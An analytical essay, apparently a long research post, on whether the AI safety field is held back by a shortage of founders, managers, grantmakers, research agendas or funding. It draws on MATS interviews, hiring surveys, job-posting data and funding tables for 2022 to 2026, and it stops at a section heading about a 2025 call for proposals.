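In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews for MATS with researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours. They began the project because they had often heard the claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leadership. They published the results that May as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*.

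They sorted people into three types. A Connector originates ideas and chooses experiments based on a theory about the problem. An Iterator runs experiments fast and learns from the results. An Amplifier knows enough about the research to be useful but is best at managing people and projects. The table shows which types each kind of employer wanted.

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
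| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Amplifiers are the most needed type of hire only in organizations of 10 to 30 people. According to yams and colleagues, smaller groups seldom needed them because the founders already had the people skills required and money was usually the limit. The need became strong as organizations approached about 20 staff.

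Simple arithmetic would produce this pattern even if the supply of managers did not change. Suppose again that one person can direct six others. A founder with six staff needs no other manager. If the organization grows to twenty people, the founder needs three managers to direct the other sixteen.

So whether the field lacks founders or managers depends partly on how it grows. It mostly needs founders if it adds new groups of seven, and managers if existing groups grow from seven to twenty. By McAleese's counts, most of the growth since 2022 came from new organizations, and in 2025 most technical organizations were probably still too small to need managers. But they may have stayed small because they could not find managers, and interviews with existing organizations can't rule this out. Founders of small groups were also judging their own ability to manage, which their staff might have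 rated differently.

According to yams and colleagues, the claim that prompted the project was somewhat accurate. It held mostly for mid-sized organizations whose leaders were overstretched, and even there people skills often mattered more than strategic insight. Some of these employers had stopped looking for managers with research vision because they found that such people were seldom willing to compromise. Most of the findings are reported without counts, so it is unclear whether the need described at organizations with about twenty staff is based on three organizations or ten. MATS also left governance groups out of the analysis because it had too little data on them.

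A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking for AI companies. They wrote that manager was the team's most important open role and that management capacity would probably limit its growth. The team had trouble finding someone with a research or engineering background who was good at managing people and enthusiastic about its agenda. Since Anthropic does not depend on donors, a lack of philanthropic money can't explain this difficulty.

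In a comment-thread reply, MATS guessed that a manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and accounts for about half of what the team produces, which makes one manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. This is one of the few numerical estimates of a manager's value, and it has the right form for a shadow price, the value of adding one more manager. It holds only if the organization can hire those people once the manager arrives and could not have hired them before. MATS also predicted that Anthropic would lower its requirements if the shortage became severe, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads.

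yams and colleagues thought that good managers were plentiful outside AI safety, and that organizations often succeeded in hiring people who had little previous contact with the field. Yet too few were coming in, and too few technical staff were moving into management, to meet the demand. If both observations are right, what the field lacks is a way to recruit managers.

### Supervisors and chiefs of staff, 2025–26

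In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted another 23 interviews for MATS, this time with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their main complaint was now a shortage of senior people who can supervise and mentor others.

The shortage sustains itself. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Organizations that can't spare anyone to train newcomers therefore look for people who need little supervision, most of them experienced researchers who could themselves supervise others. Employers compete for these researchers while juniors wait for someone to train them. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, employers trust the word of a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than interviews or publications. A few large employers had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount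 rules.

The kind of manager in short supply probably changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, the organizations with about twenty staff wanted someone to manage people and projects while existing leaders supplied the ideas. The supervisors of junior researchers needed in 2025 also have to judge which experiments are worth running, and MATS described this kind of judgement as perhaps the most elusive skill of all. An experienced manager from another industry could fill the first role but probably not the second.

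It is less clear that the field itself had changed. The 2024 interviews produced a ranking of types of people, while the 2025 interviews focused on what stops organizations from hiring. Different people conducted the two rounds, and the later one included some policy groups and government bodies. A reader who asked how well the 2024 findings had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked. Demand for Amplifiers was still growing in 2025, so there is no reason to think the mid-sized organizations had solved their problem.

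Employers also told MATS that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. If they are right, the shortage of supervisors could ease because there will be fewer people to supervise, and research vision would then be scarcer than management.

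Other employers' answers suggest a shortage of operations staff. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague heard from 38 people who run organizations working on advanced AI. These employers struggled to find excellent chiefs of staff, who coordinate an organization on behalf of its head, as well as people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. 80,000 Hours did not publish how many people it invited or how many named each profile. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review, cites two surveys, one by its own publisher and one by a grantmaker. In both, organizations had most trouble hiring chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior programme or people managers. One of the two may well be the survey of 38 people, in which case the review adds only one new source.

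A shortage of research managers is another recurring complaint. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports one insider's view that research management is a substantial bottleneck. The nonprofit said this matched what it heard from other leaders. The explanation given is that people drawn to AI safety usually want to do research themselves. By this account, a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and project managers or executive coaches can do the job well. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 interviews unless employers mean two different jobs, supporting researchers and directing their research.

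In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they had most trouble finding people who care about AI risk and can own and lead work independently. Leading work doesn't always mean managing people, since the examples include engineers with nobody reporting to them. The post, which ends by recommending BlueDot's own course, also notes that these organizations have fewer than fifty staff and can't match the pay at large technology companies. A job that stays unfilled at one salary might be filled at twice that salary. None of the published results includes the salaries employers had offered, so part of the reported shortage of senior people may be a shortage of money to pay them.

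### Job postings

Job postings avoid one weakness of interviews, because an employer who posts a job intends to hire someone. A participant in the Astra Fellowship, a training programme, analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings, from 540 organizations, that appeared on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff give each posting one or more tags for the main skills it requires, and the analyst counted the tags.

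The analyst then looked separately at leadership posts, meaning those with words such as "Chief", "Head", "Director" or "Founder" in the title, and found 349 at 142 organizations.

| Skill tag | All postings | Leadership postings |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 14% | 52% |
| Operations | 19% | 36% |
| Policy | 24% | 34% |
| Strategy | 12% (since June 2024) | 27% |
| Research | 43% | 9% |
| Information security | 19% | 6% |
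| Software engineering | 21% | 3% |

The analyst concluded that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach, and that the field should look for leaders with broader backgrounds. The data do not support so strong a conclusion. Nearly half of the leadership postings lack the management tag, although directors presumably manage something, so a missing research tag doesn't show that a post requires no knowledge of research. The analyst made a similar point about the tags, and also expected that leadership posts were heavily underrepresented, since organizations fill many of them without advertising. The sample leans towards leaders who do not set a research direction, because heads of operations often answer advertisements and people who start research groups around their own ideas do not.

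Of the postings, 148, or 4%, combined research with management, and the UK's AI Security Institute accounts for 24 of those. This is a small share for a job that 80,000 Hours and others describe as a bottleneck. But a shortage depends on how often employers fail to find someone, and the number of postings doesn't measure that, because a post filled in a week counts the same as one that stays open for a year.

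### Experienced people who could not get in

Interviews published in 2026 suggest that experienced managers from other fields struggle to find work in AI safety, which would be surprising if organizations were very short of managers. The two interviewers were themselves trying to move into the field. They first approached about twenty organizations, which led to seven interviews and one written reply. They then interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety, along with seven heads of organizations and recruitment specialists.

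The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, law, government and consulting. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven said they could no longer keep investing in the career change. Employers described vacancies that stayed open for months, and some would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. One organization received 670 applications for a post in special projects.

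These accounts might mean that the field is wasting managers it needs, but only if the applicants could have done the jobs and the posts stayed empty or went to someone worse. The interviews rely mostly on the applicants' own accounts of their ability, and the employers' evidence is mixed. One hiring manager regularly saw at least twenty candidates in a round who looked qualified to go further. Another organization found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background excelled. The interviewers did not match any rejected applicant to a vacancy that stayed open, and not all the applicants were managers.

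The sample is also skewed toward people who had trouble entering the field. Most of the professionals came forward because of the interviewers' first article, which argued that the route into the field was unreliable, and people who had changed fields without trouble had less reason to get in touch. The interviewers did not separate those who had found work from those who were still looking. So the interviews show that experienced people who want to work in AI safety often can't, but they are weak evidence that the field loses good managers this way.

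There is better evidence that employers struggle to judge people they don't know. In the first round of interviews, most of the employers had found people for such roles through personal connections, and MATS found the same reliance on trusted references in its 2025 interviews. One organization hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and this person learned enough within weeks and made a large difference. Employers disagreed about research managers, though, and one thought even a strong project manager would struggle without a research background. A reader who used to run a regional AI safety group doubted most outsiders could learn the field in weeks without extensive individual mentoring.

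An organization could test this cheaply by offering short paid trials to several applicants it would normally reject for a management post, and comparing them with the people it hires. Some employers told MATS that a similar four-week work trial would let them screen four or five times as many people. If the rejected applicants did well, the shortage would be in the ability to evaluate managers, and a programme to train more managers would not address it.

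Some researchers also moved into management out of duty. We would expect this if managers were scarce, but also if managers were plentiful and organizations trusted only their own people.

### The question nobody asked about founders

None of these studies measured the supply of founders. The attendees of the 2024 forum rated leadership and strategy as one item, and someone who gave it a 7 may have been thinking of a founder, a successor for a departing head or a good planner. In the study of job postings, founders are in the same category as heads and directors.

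The 2024 interviews came closest to addressing this question, but a reader commented that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations, because the answer depends on one's strategy for the whole field. Most small groups form around one Connector's ideas and don't need a second, so they would report low demand for Connectors whether the field had too many potential founders or too few. The 2025 interviews included some founders, but MATS asked them about hiring. Employers mostly wanted people to carry out existing research programmes, while MATS thought that training people who can set new agendas might be worth more to the field.

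Of the 18 experienced professionals, five had started building something of their own, such as a consultancy, and three more were exploring the idea. So some people are willing to found things, but they turned to it after failing to get hired, and the interviews don't cover whether their projects were good or whether a funder would back them.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews all the posts and documents a reviewer could find from roughly the previous three years. The reviewer found anecdotes about how hard it is to find leaders and founders, but no systematic data either way. They guessed that the field gains a few tens of new organizations a year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful make a real difference. They also guessed that the field could use more founders, but thought it equally possible that there are enough potential founders and too little support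 for them. Organizations may also struggle to hire a head without outsiders noticing, because a researcher steps in and the vacancy disappears.

The reviewer, who had been in the field for four months and had also analysed the job postings, warned that the review relied heavily on a few sources, especially Ryan Kidd and MATS. Kidd managed the 2024 interview project, helped direct the one in 2025 and commented on a draft of the review. 80,000 Hours helped design the 2024 forum survey, ran the survey of 38 heads and supplied the data on job postings. Most respondents are anonymous, so nobody can count how many took part in more than one study. But McAleese found only 116 organizations in the whole field, so the overlap is probably large. Some of the agreement between these studies that managers are scarce therefore probably comes from the same people answering more than once.

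The reviewer wanted to know, among other things, whether incubators struggle to find good founders or have more than they can take. Incubators could answer this from their records of how many people applied and why they turned applicants down. The reviewer knew of none that had published anything about a scarcity of promising founders.

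## Funding records and the concentration of money

Grant records show what funders paid for, so they are firmer evidence than what employers say they need. But they leave out applicants whom funders rejected and people who never applied because they expected rejection. Some of those people might have become founders.

### Totals and shares

No single count covers every year since 2021, so the table combines two sources. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, is the most useful for the earlier years and adds up the grants in the main funds' databases. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform where people post projects for donors to support, is the most useful for 2025 and 2026. In the table, SFF is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and LTFF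 is the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects.

| Year | Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving | Other funders | Total listed | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over $70M | FTX Future Fund $32M (to August), LTFF about $5M | about $107M | about 65% |
| 2023 | $46M | SFF $30M, LTFF $4.3M | $80M | 57% |
| 2024 | $63.6M | SFF $13.2M, LTFF $4M | $81M | 79% |
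| 2025 | $409M | Longview $60M, SFF $35M, Macroscopic $30M, AISTOF about $15M, Schmidt Sciences $10M, Manifund $6M, LTFF $1.2M | $566M | 72% |
| 2026 (expected) | $1B | OpenAI Foundation $250M, Longview $200M, Macroscopic $100M, Astralis $100M, SFF $64M, Lightcone Commons $45M, AISTOF $40M, five others $53M | $1.85B | 54% |

The table has no row for 2021 because one-off cryptocurrency gifts dominate that year's total. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and grantmaking nonprofit, received a donation worth $665 million, which McAleese leaves out of his chart. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the field's oldest organization, received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. Open Philanthropy's grants that year included $11 million for a Berkeley research group to spend over five years. Multi-year grants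 like this make annual totals fluctuate.

The 2022 row has no figure for SFF. McAleese put SFF's AI safety grants since 2019 at $53 million, of which $30 million came in 2023, so SFF cannot have given more than $23 million in 2022. Even if it gave that much, Open Philanthropy's share of the listed money would be at least 54%.

Most of the jump from $81 million to $566 million comes from differences in what the two sources count, not from growth. They define AI safety differently, and McAleese left out smaller funds, individual donors and companies' spending on their own safety teams. In the comments on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a reader who included more of these reached $189 million a year. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023 and at about 20 times AI safety's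 total for 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety. On that estimate, the total may hardly have grown in 2025.

The shares are more reliable than the totals. Todd estimated in early 2025 that more than half of the field's philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, and every row is consistent with that. The 2025 share falls only to 67% if we count Coefficient Giving's dedicated AI fund ($324 million) but not its fund for catastrophic risks in general. The 54% for 2026 is less certain because it is based on plans. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, had published no list of its AI safety grants by November, and the share is 62% if we exclude the foundation. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected $350 million from Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and the November edition cut that to $200 million.

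The funders are also less separate than they look in the table. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, supplies $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. He also supplies several million for Lightcone Commons, a new fund run by Habryka's organization. Open Philanthropy provided about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022.

### How one funder can make founders look scarce

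Suppose a researcher will leave her job to start an organization only if she has at least an even chance of raising money. There are four funders, and each would back her with a probability of 30%. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

and she goes ahead. If the other three copy the largest funder's verdict, her chance is 30%, and she stays in her job. The largest funder has the same bar in both cases, but in the second it never receives her application and may conclude that founders are rare. One other funder with a mind of its own would raise her chance to 51%, just enough.

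There is some evidence of this copying. In 2023, one LTFF manager said his impression was that other funders lacked either the technical knowledge or the nerve to back technical projects that Open Philanthropy had passed over, and instead saved their money, took cues from Open Philanthropy or funded low-risk choices. But funders may also turn down the same applicant because the applicant is weak, in which case independent judgment would add little. Grant records can't distinguish these explanations because they omit would-be founders who stayed in their jobs.

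Funding records show how few funders consider applications from strangers. In November 2026, Manifund marked six of its thirteen funders as open to general applications, and those six expected to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, did not answer most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation had no way to apply for AI safety work. Coefficient Giving mostly finds its grants through its own research, but it accepts proposals under particular calls, including one for founders. The share open to strangers is therefore well above 8%, but they still have far fewer places to apply than the totals suggest.

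Small first grants became harder to get just as total funding grew. The LTFF gave $5–6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants until 2024, then $1.2 million in 20 grants in 2025, and it announced its closure in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed friction with its host institution over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Two newcomers took over some of this work. BlueDot Impact, the training organization, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year, averaging about $7,000. A new programme called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 and it funded 33, at an average of $30,000, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Endorsement may be a low bar, but this is the clearest case in the records of a funder having more plausible projects than it had money to support.

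### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and would not enter new ones for the time being. By Todd's account, the AI-related areas that lost its support were:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- work on digital sentience, meaning whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally
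- organizations associated with the rationalist community, such as LessWrong and MIRI
- many think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear influenced by an American funder

Moskovitz explained the change in terms of attention and conviction more than money. He wrote that every area takes some of his energy, including defending grants against criticism, and that he minds this more where he lacks conviction. Open Philanthropy warned that its staff would set a higher bar for grants likely to take up Good Ventures' limited attention, and called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk. In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed course, becoming open to work on digital minds and, case by case, to a wider range of right-of-center AI policy.

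Five per cent of one foundation's budget can be nearly all the money in a niche. Habryka made this point to Muehlhauser about right-of-center AI policy. A lack of founders in the areas Good Ventures left is therefore weaker evidence of a lack of people. The exits don't explain a lack of founders in interpretability or AI control, which Good Ventures never left.

Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building other funding channels. He had worked on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to help more donors fund such causes. He said he stopped work on Lightspeed Grants largely because Open Philanthropy cut its funding for everything his organization did apart from LessWrong. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted the complaint at first, because Tallinn already wanted to give and it seemed natural for him to pay for the grantmaking infrastructure.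 Moskovitz was sorry to hear that his advisers might have dissuaded anyone from finding other donors. He said that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a more plural field, and that he became fixated on the subject after FTX collapsed.

According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want no single source to supply more than a minority of their money, and policy groups in particular are judged by who funds them. If a grantee lets one donor provide at most a fraction *s* of its budget, each dollar from elsewhere allows *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars from that donor. That is one dollar if the limit is one half, and 50 cents if it is one third. Suppose a group has good plans for $6 million, a limit of one half and $1 million from other donors. It can spend only $2 million, even if Good Ventures would pay the remaining $4 million.

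To Good Ventures, this would look like a lack of grantees, though the group is short of money. Coefficient Giving also says that it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This fits the explanation from concentrated funding, which predicts that an extra dollar from an independent donor does more good than one from the main funder. However, Coefficient Giving published the range while trying to recruit donors and did not show how it reached it.

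### The collapse of the Future Fund

The arrival and collapse of FTX's Future Fund is the closest thing to an experiment in the funding record. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese estimates that the fund, which opened in February 2022, had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. The largest grants he lists are $5 million for Elicit, an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. At that pace the fund would have given around $60 million a year, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and many grantees had to return money they had received after 11 August.

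After this money was lost, funders raised their standards and teams reported that they could not hire, which suggests that the field was not short only of founders. Open Philanthropy also gave less in 2023 than in 2022, and it raised its bar, citing the smaller total available. An LTFF manager said that more projects were applying to his fund because other sources had gone. He wrote that the fund had once been short of good applications or of time to assess them, but that in 2023 its main limits were money and a strategic vision. Even if its income doubled, he expected to prioritize independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations.

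In a discussion that year, a commenter reported that the Center for AI Safety had stopped hiring for lack of money, that FAR AI could hire only one research engineer in the following months, and that fewer than half of one MATS cohort had received grants for independent research. The commenter later added that these cases did not prove a shortage of money, because the value of the organizations was too uncertain. Marius Hobbhahn replied that independent research suits few junior people, so some of the grant refusals may have been correct.

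New organizations kept appearing after FTX failed, as McAleese's 2025 count showed, and Apollo Research got $882,000 from SFF in its first year. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five new grantmaking bodies launched since the beginning of 2023. So a sharp fall in money did not stop people from founding organizations, though they might have founded more with FTX's money. The effect of losing that money is hard to isolate, because ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX failed and brought many newcomers and some new donors into the field.

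FAR AI is a cleaner case, because much of the organization stayed the same while its funding grew. In 2023 it was reportedly hiring one engineer. Two years later it had commitments of over $30 million from several funders and was planning a large expansion, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It may have become better run or chosen better projects in the meantime, which could be why the funders came. But a group that expands when money arrives was probably not held back mainly by its managers.

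Some people had left jobs to start projects with FTX's money. One commenter later suggested that perhaps hundreds of people made career decisions in 2022 that made sense only while the fund existed, but said the number was hard to estimate. Anyone who watched this happen had a good reason to wait for more reliable funding before founding something.

### Two accounts of 2023

In the summer of 2023, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote that alignment grantmaking was now limited by funding. One reader agreed and thought this had been true for months. But another had heard from Open Philanthropy's staff that they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough.

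Ajeya Cotra's account supports the view that a shortage of staff limited grantmaking. She was the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical grants, and had started in November 2022, the month of the FTX bankruptcy. She spent her first months on applicants who had lost FTX money, many of them academics, and then on renewing existing grants. She held off on open calls for proposals because she could not have kept up with the replies. One colleague was due to join in October.

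Cotra also explained why founders were less likely to get funding than other applicants. Seed money for a new organization, especially one with young and inexperienced founders, often caused complications that grants for academic research or a career change did not. Open Philanthropy therefore applied a different and higher bar to funding someone to start an organization than to funding the same person for a PhD. Its senior staff had not had time to settle a policy on such grants, so each one took more thought than usual, which made her more reluctant to take them on.

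Wentworth and Cotra were probably both right, but about different applicants. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging $1.3 million, and the LTFF made 135 averaging $38,000. Checking a grant takes time whatever its size, so a funder short of staff gets the most from each hour by making large grants to groups it already knows. Small applicants go to the smaller funds, which are out of money. If so, the shortage of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy made money the constraint for individuals and new groups in 2023.

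Cotra's higher bar for funding new organizations matters for the argument about founders because a capable person who could get a grant to study but not to start an organization would sensibly study. If Open Philanthropy's bar was right, and young founders do run into the troubles she described, this saved money and effort. If it was too high, the field's largest funder was steering potential founders into doctoral programs before it went looking for people to start organizations.

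### Grantmakers as the bottleneck, 2026

Three years later the money had returned, and the main complaint was now about grantmakers. Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team to join the Astralis Foundation, spent twenty minutes on an estimate and guessed, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating AI safety grants full-time. They had directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and would direct over a billion in 2026, so each was responsible for tens of millions. He had regularly seen proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to assess them. He argued that donors would give more if there were more people to find them good projects.

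Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog in May 2026, expected Coefficient Giving to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI work that year. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. When a strong candidate turned the job down, Coefficient Giving often ended up with one fewer grantmaker, and the money went unspent for another year. He was advertising these jobs, and extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

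The best evidence for the claim comes from Coefficient Giving's hiring. Its technical team tripled in size over about a year, and its grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, while by its own account the impact per dollar stayed about the same. This is the second sign of a binding constraint, that output rises with the input. But the team also launched a large call for proposals in 2025, and more capable AI models had made more safety experiments possible. Any of these changes could have raised the number of good grants.

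In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025), who heads Open Philanthropy, said that it had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety in 2024 and that this was too slow. One reason was staffing, since qualified senior people had been hard to hire and a search for an outside expert to lead the work had failed. The other was that Open Philanthropy had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants and took too long to notice that progress in AI was making such research more useful. Hiring more grantmakers might not have raised spending much if they shared this pessimism.

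lukeprog's most important argument is that grantmakers can produce founders by searching for them. If he is right, a funder can buy its way out of a shortage of founders. The price is a grantmaker's time, since active grantmaking takes far more staff hours per dollar than judging proposals or renewing grants. He does not say how many founders a year of searching yields, beyond reporting strong success so far.

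Buhl, a commenter who had done some incubator work, argued that founding one organization yourself is usually better than getting others to found a couple, because it is hard to convey a vision and hard to find capable people who aren't already doing something as good. By this reasoning, a grantmaker would usually have to find more than two extra founders to justify not becoming one. Hazell partly agrees. He thinks starting and scaling very ambitious organizations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking, but considers the choice a close call for a senior person who could do either.

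### Five organizations with room for $10 million

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes assessed grants for SFF, raised the most awkward objection. He thought five organizations could each use another $10 million: METR, Apollo Research, MATS, Palisade (which studies what AI systems can do) and Tarbell (which supports journalists who cover AI). SFF hires part-time staff who investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups like these. He wrote that if this is easy and works, Coefficient Giving should do the same, and if it is hard, SFF is doing harm. He could not see how SFF could be useful while Coefficient Giving was desperate for grantmakers and these groups were still short of money.

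lukeprog declined to discuss the five and gave four reasons why a good organization may still have a gap. They point to different constraints:

| Reason for the gap | What would close it |
|---|---|
| The organization wants other donors, whose money is scarcer | More independent funders |
| It could use the money well, but less well than other grantees | More money overall, or a lower bar |
| It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and nobody can recheck every grantee every few months | Grantmakers' time, or simpler renewals |
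| It is waiting in the queue for renewal or expansion | Grantmakers' time |

Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. None is a shortage of founders, since all five organizations already had leaders. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the past year, so the gaps affected their expansion rather than their survival. Alexander offered his list as a quick proof of concept, and $50 million is 5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to give that year. The list therefore does not show that money could replace grantmakers across the field.

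lukeprog's answer about SFF was that it responds to applications, whereas most of the new staff's time would go into strategy and active grantmaking. He also suspected that SFF's part-time assessors sometimes lacked information that made him doubt a grantee. What SFF did that year gives some support to both men. Its main 2026 round recommended $63 million in 115 grants, against its own forecast of $14–28 million, with ten staff and twelve part-time assessors. Nearly half of the money was Moskovitz's, so the donor behind Coefficient Giving was placing some of his money through the very process Alexander had recommended. But the chief executive of SFF's operating company admitted that the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some assessors, and that some recommended applications had gone no further.

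The number of grantmakers a funder needs depends heavily on how it finds grants. In November 2026, Coefficient Giving had the equivalent of about 75 people working on AI, including a share of its operations and communications staff, and expected to spend $13 million per person. AISTOF, a pooled fund that aims to fill urgent gaps quickly, expected to give $40 million with one person. A fund can move money this quickly by following a few trusted people into grants others have already examined, but it would be hard to search for founders at that speed.

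### Twenty-eight staff per grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, made a rough estimate of grantmakers' workload. He divided his estimate of 1,400 people in the field by about 50 full-time grantmakers, which gives 28 people each, or about three organizations if the average one has ten staff. He would expect one grantmaker to handle more than that, especially since many grants are renewals and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments that need no grants.

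A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant number is how many people *could* work in the field if someone funded them. The grantmaker said that much of the job is bringing new people in, and that even renewals involve advising on plans and helping with hiring. Abramovitch was unconvinced. He wrote that everyone would agree some grantmakers should do other work if the ratio were one to one, so the ratio must be somewhat informative. He added that grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves if judging or creating projects is harder than finding money for them.

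The ratio of people in the field to grantmakers is too uncertain to settle much. It would be 60 with 3,000 people and fifty grantmakers, but 10 with 1,400 people and the 140 staff on Manifund's list, who include support staff. Abramovitch's calculation does weaken the claim that more grantmakers are needed to look after existing grantees, since it is hard to believe that this work fills fifty people's time. The case for hiring many more grantmakers then depends on active grantmaking, and so on whether searching for founders produces good ones. Aaron Scher had already raised this question through a different argument, asking for evidence that active grantmaking works.

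The hiring round suggests that the shortage may be of managers. According to a rejection email that an applicant posted under lukeprog's article, Coefficient Giving received over 1,500 applications for the roles. Most were presumably unsuitable, and the email said the better ones showed strengths such as a good grasp of the field and strong project proposals. lukeprog had earlier given managers' limited time as one of several reasons the organization kept a high bar instead of hiring the next-best candidates. Many recent graduates had done well as grantmakers, but his team could take on only so many before it needed more experienced people to manage them.

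One commenter answered that he should then hire more managers, who could manage more grantmakers. Another doubted that managers' time could be worth more than millions of dollars left idle. lukeprog did not give his other reasons. If his explanation is right, money sat idle because there were too few grantmakers, and there were too few grantmakers because too few people could manage them. Mid-sized research organizations had reported the same shortage of managers to MATS. By mid-October 2026 Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles and directed would-be founders to its new call for organizations. It is unclear from the page whether the team had filled its places or had reached the limit of what its managers could handle.

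### Anthropic's shareholders and other new money

Funding is likely to grow further. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned a little over 1.8% of the company, so at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion. Later trading implied a valuation more than twice as high. Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match those gifts. Spending 5% of the founders' $37.8 billion each year would provide $1.9 billion a year, about as much as all the funders in the table expected to give in 2026.

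Much of the money from Anthropic's founders and staff may go to causes other than AI safety. The co-founders' pledges are not legally binding, and most of the money can be spent only after the company goes public or shares are sold privately. An Anthropic employee warned that preparing to go public does not mean the company will, and another commenter recalled what had happened to people who relied on FTX. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund's list contained no fund set up by Anthropic's founders or staff.

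Other new money had already arrived. Astralis, which pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, planned to move around $100 million in 2026. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund for individuals and young organizations. The fund aims to give applicants a first answer within 21 days. Lightcone Commons raised its estimate of what its opening round would distribute from $15–25 million to about $45 million. Its assessors work part-time, like SFF's, and it hopes to run a round every month. These funds are small compared with Coefficient Giving, but applicants it has refused or kept waiting can now try several other funders.

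How far money from Anthropic's shareholders would reduce concentration depends on who advises them. If they hire Coefficient Giving, its grantmakers will direct more of the field's money. If they give on their own, founders will have more funders to approach, but some groups will not want the money. An organization that tests Anthropic's models or campaigns for laws Anthropic opposes has a reason to refuse gifts from its shareholders. Astralis already accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

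## Calls for proposals and the supply of research agendas

Donors can only fund what somebody proposes. Some people in the field think there are few organizations because there are few research agendas, and that neither more money nor more founders would change this. The head of a new organization with two years' funding still has to decide what fifteen researchers will work on. If nobody has a convincing agenda, an incubator that teaches people to hire and raise money will mostly produce organizations that duplicate one another's work. In that case, it would be better to pay individual researchers, including some from other fields, to develop ideas before anyone builds a team around them.

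This was partly true once, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. When the funder first gave money to AI safety over a decade ago, a lack of talent and "strategic clarity" held it back. People now disagree about whether strategic clarity is still lacking.

If a shortage of research agendas is the binding constraint, we would expect capable managers to be idle or doing something else because they have no programme to run, and an open call for proposals to attract mostly weak ones. If a shortage of founders is the constraint, we would expect the call to attract good proposals, but from people who already have an employer, with few asking for money to start an organization.

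### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

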